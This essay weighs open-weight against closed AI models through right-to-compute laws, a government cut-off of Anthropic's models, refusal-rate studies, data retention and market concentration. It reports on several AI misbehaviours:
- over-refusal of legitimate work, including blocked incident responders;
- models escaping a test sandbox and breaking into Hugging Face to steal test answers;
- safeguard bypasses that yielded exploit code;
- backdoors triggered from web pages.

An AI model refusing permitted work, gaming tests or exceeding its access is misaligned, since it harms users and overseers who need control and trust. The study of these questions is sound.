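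### Are weights like open-source code?

The letter opens with the history of open-source software and later cites it as evidence that openness can make AI safer. Openness can make software safer because people can read the code. A programmer finds a faulty line and proposes a correction, others check it, and users install the new version.

Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. When Kimi K3 gives a wrong answer, no engineer can find the mistake by reading through its 2.8 trillion weights. An open-weight model released without its training code and data is more like a compiled program, which users can copy, run and even alter without seeing the source code.

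Advocates can reply that holding the weights still allows much better scrutiny than using an interface. A researcher can record the numbers that pass between a model's layers, change some of them, and see how the output changes. Fine-tuning may bring out behaviour that doesn't appear in response to ordinary questions. The researcher can run a million tests without a provider closing the account, and other groups can repeat them on the same model.

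This is a real advantage, and outsiders can learn more about an open model than about a closed one. But testing finds a fault only if someone tests for it. Buterin worries about hidden mechanisms that make a model serve its creator when a certain trigger appears, and a tester who does not know the trigger may never come across it. A model can therefore be open to everyone and still contain something that nobody outside the developer knows about. Calling models "just software", as Howard does, obscures this difference.

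The comparison works better for independence, since nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of a program or a model. But volunteers can keep improving a program for decades, whereas a successor to Kimi K3 needs a developer with a very large budget.

### What remains of the trainer's control

In June 2024, Howard complained that whenever he explored an idea slightly outside accepted belief, language models just repeated the accepted belief. Downloading one of those models would not have helped him. Its developer had already chosen the training data, rewarded some kinds of answer and discouraged others, and the weights reflect those choices. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, since a user can stop depending on the company and still have a model with all the company's preferences.

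Advocates answer, fairly convincingly, that the developer's influence stops growing when the model is released. From then on, the company cannot watch a particular user, react to what that user asks, or revise the model to suit a new owner or government. In Pettit's terms, that looks less like domination than like a textbook author's influence. The user can also fine-tune the model or compare it with others whose trainers had different prejudices. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2025 that people could get around the political censorship in Chinese open models, though they did not assume this would always be possible.

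The answer has two weak points. First, most people will never fine-tune anything, and those who do can correct only the biases they notice. Second, a backdoor would give the developer live control over machines it has no connection to. For example, it could put the trigger on a web page and wait for people's agents to read it.

The fourth premise would be more accurate if it said that running a model oneself ends the provider's power to refuse, watch, change or withdraw it, but leaves the trainer's earlier choices in place. The remedy for those choices is a variety of trainers, since a right to download models is worth much less if they all come from a few companies with similar views. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund public AI models as well as protect private use.

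### Does a right to think cover every tool?

Freedom of inquiry has never included a right to every tool that might help with it. A chemist, for example, may read and think anything about nerve agents but may not keep them at home.

Howard compares AI models to pens and computers, and Ng compares them to hammers. People can use all of these to do harm, and societies mostly deal with that by punishing the culprit afterwards. This works for hammers because one person with a hammer can hurt only a few people before somebody intervenes. If a model could help one person kill thousands, a later prison sentence would be little use, and no individual could pay for the damage. Howard also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but dynamite also does nothing until someone uses it, and governments still license people to make it.

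His better reply is to guard the points where someone could carry out a harmful plan. If someone could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he says, securing all those printers would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting all the world's computers. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguishes releasing a model's weights from deploying the model as part of a system. He would regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine or power grids. Inspectors can check how a hospital uses AI but not what a person does with a model at home, so for private misuse his approach has to rely on physical controls, like securing the printers, and on punishment afterwards.

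The non-domination argument also applies to the power that users hold over other people. Someone with a model that could help cause mass death has unchecked power over everyone nearby, whatever that person intends to do with it. Those neighbours can object on the same grounds as users who object to a company's power over them. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this. They want agents to carry credentials that trace their actions to an accountable person or company, and clearinghouses to check transactions between agents for fraud. They admit that their proposal does not stop malicious use and might even encourage it.

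The argument therefore still supports a presumption in favour of AI without gatekeepers. That presumption is very strong for a model that summarises letters on a laptop, and weaker for models whose worst plausible use is more serious.

### The right to compute

Montana turned this presumption into law in April 2025, becoming the first state to enact a right to compute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right on the state constitution's protections of property and free expression. Any government restriction on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply, and it puts the burden of proof on the government, as advocates want. The act defines computational resources to include hardware,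 software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. Schmauch summed up the thinking as "Computation is speech" in *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, a press release from the state's Senate Republicans.

The act protects less than its name suggests. It protects people who already have a model from restrictions by state and local government, but Congress and federal agencies can still restrict models. It doesn't bind companies, so it doesn't help a Montanan who loses a Claude account. It also leaves intellectual property law alone, so no developer has to publish weights.

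The text also acknowledges that industry leaders fear some uses of powerful computing could pose a high risk to public health and safety. Its examples of compelling interests include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. The list doesn't mention weapons, but it is open-ended, and a court would surely accept that preventing mass killing is a compelling interest. The government would find it harder to show that a particular restriction was necessary.

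Other states have considered similar laws. According to R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, has published one that is essentially identical to Montana's. Legislators in Ohio and South Carolina introduced bills. New Hampshire's version based the right on privacy as well as property and expression, which brings it closer to Buterin's concerns. Legislators sent it to interim study and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

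In *right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault defend these laws for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter technology regulation. They imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server, and they present California's bill SB 1047 as a step in that direction. They concede that the bill would not have applied to the family, because its thresholds targeted only the largest developers. They worry about the precedent, and this worry has some merit, because a threshold fixed in computing power would cover more people each year as hardware improved.

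But wrongly stopping a family from running a model is easier to reverse than wrongly letting a large developer publish a dangerous one. The state can repeal the rule and the family can start again, but nobody can recall the published copies. Requiring the government to prove that a restriction is necessary makes good sense in the family's case. For the first release of a frontier model, though, that proof may be available only after the release. Howard replies that regulation may also be impossible to undo, because it gives power to a few companies and officials who will then defend it.

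## What do users lose when someone else controls the model?

Advocates of AI without gatekeepers predict that whoever controls access to a model will eventually use that control badly. This prediction can be checked against events in 2025 and 2026, when developers and governments withdrew models, changed them, refused legitimate work and kept records of what people wrote. Users lost very little in some of these cases, and in at least one the gatekeeper was arguably protecting other people.

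### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

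The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Lawyers call it an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

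The two sides disagree about why it happened. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

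Anthropic called the flaws minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which a US government order could not have switched off. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order took away very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

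On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement left users with a less useful service for that work.

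The practical damage seems to have been small. *Total Recall*, from the technology consultancy Forrester, notes that the models were only days old and that most businesses had not yet built them into anything important. Some users lost more. The European Union, for example, had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The June case is much better evidence of how fast a model can disappear than of what happens when a hospital has relied on it for two years.

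Some Europeans suspected a deliberate "kill switch". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks it more likely that officials had a safety concern and used the only legal tool available, which happened to apply to foreigners. This is more plausible, since Americans lost access too. It fits the advocates' argument about misjudgement better than their argument about abuse. Access could be cut off again, since Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

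### When the government is the customer

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Bove, the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court when the June letter arrived, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious and says the June order could look to Anthropic like another step in a campaign to punish it.

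Advocates of open weights can reasonably take this as a warning, because a customer who depends on one company is also exposed to that company's disputes. But the Pentagon dispute is also the best recorded example of a developer's control over its model doing some good. If the Pentagon had held the weights, it would not have needed Anthropic's permission to use the model for surveillance. People who fear governments more than companies have some reason to want developers to keep the power to refuse such uses.

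### Retired and altered models

Developers also withdraw models for ordinary business reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but these users wanted to keep GPT-4o, and only OpenAI could let them do so.

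GPT-4o also shows why a developer might need this control. In April 2025, an update made the model flatter users excessively, and OpenAI reversed it for everyone within days. OpenAI could not have done this with downloaded copies.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which both supporters and opponents of open weights now cite, began at OpenAI, a closed developer. OpenAI was testing unreleased models on a cybersecurity task with their safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the models were trying to cheat by stealing the test's answers. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for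 several days. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its system had done it.

Hugging Face's staff used AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what an attacker had touched. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the closed models they tried first were no help, because the work required submitting large amounts of real attack material and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attack data, and the stolen passwords and keys it referred to, never left the company's systems.

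The refusal clearly did harm, or at least wasted time during an emergency. Hugging Face advises other defenders to keep an open model ready, but adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company was also unusually well equipped for a victim. A small firm under attack would have to rent a suitable server, install the model and learn to use it while the intruder was still inside its systems. Most organisations would benefit more from a provider that could quickly recognise a genuine investigator than from access to an open model's weights.

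### How often models refuse harmless requests

A single incident cannot show how common such refusals are. Researchers estimate this with sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Current models wrongly refuse few of the prompts in the older sets. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it tested consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in one well-known set. On a newer and harder set, the range was 15% to 45%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so someone who wants help with a cover letter will rarely be refused, though a toxicologist or a security engineer will be refused more often.

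The same paper separates blocks by the provider's filters from refusals by the model itself. On one set of hard but harmless prompts, the filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. So about three quarters of the wrongful rejections came from the filter, which a model on the user's own machine doesn't have.

Many of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic explains in its post on Fable's return that it sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who tricks the filter slightly then reaches only the harmless material inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. That may well be the right choice for a model with strong hacking skills, but the users whose harmless requests are blocked have no say in it.

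Providers differ widely in how often their models refuse biology prompts. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins, running each prompt five times. The prompts in each set differed only in their target, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. The least restrictive model refused 0.1% of the time and the most restrictive 94.6%.

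Two thirds of those prompts concern germs or toxins, so a high refusal rate does not mean that a model is usually wrong. What counts is whether it refuses the risky prompts and answers the harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, which here amounts to

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that perfectly separated safe work from dangerous work would score 1, and one that refused everything would score 0. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored highest at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky prompts, so a laboratory that upgraded to it got a model that was worse at telling safe work from dangerous work.

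Telling a model that the work is legitimate can make it more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students who were defending computer systems in an American competition. Models refused 12.2% of all requests, 21.8% of those that claimed authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the claim from the requests that included it, the refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but a model still cannot check such a claim, and a criminal can type the same words.

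Running a model locally does not necessarily solve this. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect in small models that a court or law firm could run on its own premises, which refused more when the prompt mentioned legal authority. A local user can at least switch to another model or fine-tune the current one without anyone's permission.

Developers also use refusals for purposes that have little to do with crime. Fable's safeguards limit its help with building frontier language models, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of slowing such work down, so the limit may be sincere caution. But it also lets Anthropic decide how much its customers may use its product to compete with it.

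### What providers record

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had required it to keep nothing. Anthropic wants the records because some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker might reword a blocked question hundreds of times until one version gets through, and a filter that checks each request separately would miss the pattern.

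Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that a person may read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. It can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. Many businesses declined to use Fable because of the new rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

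Courts can override a provider's deletion rules. In 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. Those users were not parties to the case. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts because it had never kept their data.

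Local use protects people well against this kind of exposure, since no provider holds a record that it could leak, study or hand over. But chat programs usually save conversations on the user's own disk, where a court, a thief or a spouse can still get them. An employer that runs the model can also log everything its staff type. However, a court that wants a local user's records normally has to go to that person, who then knows about the demand and can contest it.

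### Remedies that leave the weights with the developer

Customers can limit a provider's power without downloading a model. They can bargain for better terms, hide their data from the provider, apply for special access or use several companies at once.

| Remedy | Wrongful refusal | Observation | Withdrawal or change by the developer | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention contract | No help | The developer keeps no record, but software still checks each request | No help | No help |
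| Confidential computing | No help | The host cannot read requests, if the hardware is sound | Can reveal a change but not prevent it | No help |
| Vetted access | Fewer refusals for approved users | The developer knows exactly who the user is | No help | The government may decide who stays approved |
| Several providers | Another model may accept the request | More companies see the data | Another model is ready | Helps if the order does not reach them all |
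| Own copy of an open-weight model | No outside filter, though the model may still refuse | Requests stay on the user's machine | The copy keeps working | The copy keeps working, though using it could become illegal |

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider promises to delete each request once the model has answered it. For a bank or a law firm, that removes most of the danger from leaks and court orders. But the promise may not cover the next model, as Anthropic's customers found in June. They could keep their old terms only by staying with older models.

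Anthropic has since offered them a compromise, announced in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under this scheme, the customer stores the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for misuse and sends any warning to the customer's staff. More than 100 companies helped design the scheme, so it probably meets the needs of large businesses. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with zero retention, but Anthropic reserves the right in *Covered Models* to modify or withdraw that arrangement.

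OpenAI took advantage of its rival's unpopular rule. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised eligible business customers that it would keep none of their data, and previewed a system that looks for misuse across many requests without letting staff read them. The DeepLearning.AI article objects that software has to read the data to scan it, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

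Private individuals get very little from these privacy protections. Zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and Anthropic also keeps consumer conversations. The argument from free inquiry is mostly about ordinary people, but the companies have built their best privacy protection for banks.

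Confidential computing could do more for users because it relies on hardware instead of a promise. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, the sealed hardware that Buterin wants for his remote requests. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed statement from the processor that identifies the software running inside, a step called remote attestation. If the statement does not match the published version, the device sends nothing. If the statement also covered the weights, users could tell when a provider had swapped the model.

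Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team at OpenAI that builds such systems, argues in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that they can support strong safeguards without routine human access to the data. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are hard because each new version has a different signature, so somebody has to check that it is still safe to trust, and most users will leave that to the company that wrote it. Even perfect hardware would protect only the user's secrets, and the provider could still refuse the request or close the account.

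Under vetted access, a developer checks who a professional is and then relaxes the filters that cause refusals, as Anthropic does for Mythos users. The check happens outside the conversation, so it avoids the problem that Campbell and colleagues found with claims of authorisation. Vetted access would also have suited Hugging Face if the company had obtained approval before the attack. But approval remains at the developer's discretion. Anthropic declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, early access to Mythos 5.1 while giving it to similar American organisations, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. An independent security researcher in Nairobi has much less bargaining power than a government body.

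In June, government action cut off all Mythos users, including those who had been vetted. Tech Policy Press reports that when the Commerce Department relented, it first restored access to organisations on a list attached to its letter. The list covered those organisations' foreign employees, so the government was now deciding which foreigners could use an American company's model.

Using several providers is the simplest remedy, and probably the best value for most businesses. Customers who lost Fable could switch the same evening to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model. Weidener and colleagues also found a huge spread in refusal rates, so work that one company blocks will often get through at another. The weakness is that nearly all the leading closed developers are American. During the same weeks, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US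 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Customers can add a provider in another country, but that provider is also subject to a government's control.

### What a downloaded copy changes

A downloaded copy of a model can partly protect a user from an order that the developer has to obey, which no arrangement with the developer can do. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and both he and the *Harvard Law Review* essay question whether merely using a model over the internet counts as an export. But the same regulations exempt software that is already widely available. A letter like the one in June would therefore probably fail against a model that anyone can download, and nobody could enforce it by switching off a few servers.

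A government could still outlaw use of the model, and a hospital would obey, so owning a copy would not keep its system running for long. But the government would have to publish the rule, apply it to everyone with a copy, and defend it against anyone who challenged it. In June, the government only had to write privately to one company, and users found out when the model was gone.

Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law. If officials had been right about the danger in June, the speed of the shutdown would have been a great advantage, and no order could have stopped an open model that way.

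## Do open weights spread power?

A hospital that runs its own copy of GLM-5.3 no longer depends on a provider's goodwill. Many advocates also claim that open weights keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper she led, counted decentralised control among the advantages of publishing weights, but argued that extreme risks could outweigh the advantages for some forthcoming models.

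Power here can mean the power that model companies have over their customers, that states have over other states and their own citizens, or that the owners of the most capable systems could have over everyone else. There is plenty of market evidence about customers, some evidence about states, and almost none about the owners of the most capable systems, so that last part of the argument has to rest on theory.

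### Companies and their customers

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 staff, was spending more each month on AI models than on salaries. In June 2026 it switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4, and its costs for running models fell by about 95%, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Requests succeeded as often as before, but answers were slightly slower. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers and nearly halved its AI spending while its use kept growing.

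A company can make a switch like this without running a model on its own machines. It needs a rival model that can handle routine work and software that can send requests to it. Open weights help because several hosts can sell access to the same model and undercut one another.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates how much American businesses use open models, based on a September survey of nearly 400 people who make AI decisions at these businesses. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, gives the report's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Over a year, open models' share of the tokens that American businesses used rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. A 19% share of tokens is consistent with about 4% of spending because open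 models cost less than a fifth as much per token.

Over the same year, the closed companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increased their combined share of business spending on AI deployment from 50% to 69%. 许 reports in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic kept raising the prices of their flagship models while Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less. Cheap open models seem to have taken over much routine work without lowering the price of the hardest work.

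OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows the same split more starkly. OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through one interface, and open-weight models processed 78% of its tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. The 78% is a poor guide to the whole market because OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and late November, but this overstates the effect of competition because agents reread the same text many times, and repeated input costs about an eighth as much as new input.

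Few companies use this alternative. The payments company Ramp found that 6.1% of its customers that spend money on AI paid for platforms hosting open models in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). In June, the median company using such a platform spent about 23 times as much on AI per employee as the median AI-spending business, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. So the companies with a practical alternative are mostly heavy and experienced users. A small business with a ChatGPT subscription benefits only if competition for those users eventually lowers the price it pays.

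### Is the open market less concentrated?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal sellers score 0.1. American antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on model interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, which gives a score of about 0.41. Within spending on open models, it estimates that Moonshot's Kimi receives 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai's GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%, which also gives about 0.41.

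On this measure, open weights have created a second market as concentrated as the first. But Moonshot gets much less power from its 61% than Anthropic gets from its 55%. Moonshot cannot cut off a customer who uses Kimi through Fireworks, and if it raises its own price, its customers can move to another host. 凤凰网 says that although American businesses overwhelmingly choose Chinese open models, the model companies are not the ones making the money.

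Leading open developers can also lose their position quickly. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced Hugging Face downloads back to 2020. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of them until late 2022, then lost ground to online communities and unaffiliated developers, and later to Chinese companies. Longpre and colleagues thought downloads might be starting to concentrate again around DeepSeek and Qwen.

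They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries that compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models. Many businesses need such help. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that only 10% of AI developers in Menlo's survey trained models further for their own purposes, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026), and relied on Fireworks to run models during training. This made Cursor less dependent on closed developers but more dependent on Fireworks and the makers of its chips.

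David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the general form of this objection in a 2024 *Nature* article on why "open" AI systems are actually closed. They argued that even when a model is published, a few large companies still control the data centres, data and skilled staff needed to build and run one. Those companies can also absorb improvements made by unpaid outsiders, and can invoke openness to fend off regulation. Nvidia's part in the July 2026 letter is consistent with this argument, since wider use of open models would increase chip sales (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*).

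The objection was stronger when Meta was the main open developer. Moonshot and Z.ai are startups, and their models hurt some large companies. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites a source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration. The source said that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that the threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations easily explains their opposition. Open weights therefore reduce the power of companies that sell models. Much of that power goes to companies that rent out computers or make chips, and the rest goes to customers.

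### Who can afford the next release?

Customers keep this bargaining power only if someone keeps publishing good models. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Nathan Lambert argues that fewer and fewer companies will. The cost of training a model near the frontier is rising into the billions of dollars, and a company that gives its model away gives up its best chance of earning that money back. Lambert expects plenty of small open models, because they complement products that companies can sell. But he thinks Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai will run into financial trouble within a few years if they keep publishing their best models.

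Nvidia can pay for open models out of its chip profits, but Lambert gives three reasons it might stop. Its models could start competing with its biggest customers. Those customers could design their own chips and cut into the profits that pay for the models. Or Nvidia could succeed so well that it prefers to keep its best model for itself.

Lambert's remedy is a consortium in which many companies that need open models share the cost. If a model cost $2 billion, ten members would pay $200 million each and fifty would pay $40 million. In return, they could influence the model's size and get early access. Lambert admits his instinct is that such a project would fail, because training a good model takes a single focused team and a consortium has to please everyone. He thinks economic pressure will lead companies to form one anyway. Dean Ball, then an independent policy writer and now at OpenAI,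 told Lambert that a global consortium would probably be a bad outcome for the world, and Lambert agreed that its AI would be worse.

Since Lambert wrote in April 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai have both published stronger models, so the squeeze has not come yet. Even if it did, the open models available in July would remain in use, because nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. As long as anyone can run Kimi K3, no company can charge much more than the cost of running it for work that K3 does well. But this limit on prices applies only to what existing open models can do. If releases stopped, closed companies could charge as much as customers would pay for everything that newer models did better, and the range of such work would grow every month.

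### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Dean Ball says foreign governments already feared that an American president would switch off their public services in a dispute, and gives Brazil as an example. He made the point in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, an interview recorded before the US government cut off Fable and Mythos. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the cut-off showed this danger was real and may push countries towards Chinese AI.

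Many developers are already building on Chinese models. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Nearly all of these were built on Alibaba's Qwen family. The count favours small models, which hobbyists and researchers adapt most, so it is a poor measure of which models governments use. But CFG, a European think tank, reports in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen and that Huawei sells DeepSeek-based services in Africa.

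CFG warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". This is true, but the two dependencies differ. The US government can cut off access to a closed American model overnight, whereas the Chinese government cannot stop Singapore from running a copy of Qwen it has already installed. The Chinese developer can still stop releasing new versions, and the training may have left biases or backdoors that Singapore cannot find. A government that mainly fears a sudden shutdown is therefore safer with the open Chinese model, but one that fears espionage may not be, and it could reasonably keep both kinds of model for different jobs.

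Access to new open-weight models is less secure than access to copies already downloaded. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions, and Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on new open-weight models. Uren suspected that the "golden age" of capable open-weight models was ending. Either government could leave Singapore with an ageing model by cutting off new releases, without touching the copies already there.

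Sovereignty also requires computing capacity and engineers. CFG puts the European Union's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 5% to 6%, against about 75% for the United States. It also reports that Europe has fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 vacancies in advanced AI engineering. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, publishes some of its models, but CFG places them 6 to 12 months behind the leaders and says they cost more per token. CFG wants European governments to use their roughly €2 trillion a year in public purchasing to support European open-weight developers, but not to insist on open models where closed ones are much better.

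With open weights, a country without a frontier laboratory can keep essential services running through a dispute and adapt a model to its own language and laws. But it has no say in what the next model will be like unless it helps pay for one.

### What a government can do to its own citizens

Ball became interested in AI policy because he expected governments to want control over a technology that people would need to think and speak freely. He thought some of their reasons would be legitimate and others would come from a desire for power. He calls open weights the "insurance policy" in that conflict. A citizen with a model on a laptop can still ask about a banned book after the government has ordered every provider to refuse.

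But governments can download the same models, and then no developer can refuse them as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. A developer can forbid surveillance in the licence but can do little to enforce that against a state. CFG points to allegations that military users adopted Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited it.

Mass surveillance with an open-weight model would cost a government little. Suppose it wants the model to read 1,000 tokens of private messages a day from each of 10 million citizens. Those 10 billion tokens would cost about $1,300 a day at Menlo's average price for open models and $7,000 at the average price for closed models, which is also trivial for a state. A closed provider's price is therefore a much smaller obstacle than its refusal, which a government can avoid by using open weights.

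The most powerful repressive governments can get models from their own companies, so open release makes the most difference to those that can't, though even those governments might find a foreign company willing to sell them a closed service. But a government starts with advantages over its opponents, including access to people's messages, the police and usually the data centres. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research finding that digital surveillance and control of information help rulers suppress opposition. Local models protect private reading and writing, which matters a great deal to a dissident. But where the state already has the phone records, local models probably help surveillance more than resistance.

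### Controls after Mythos

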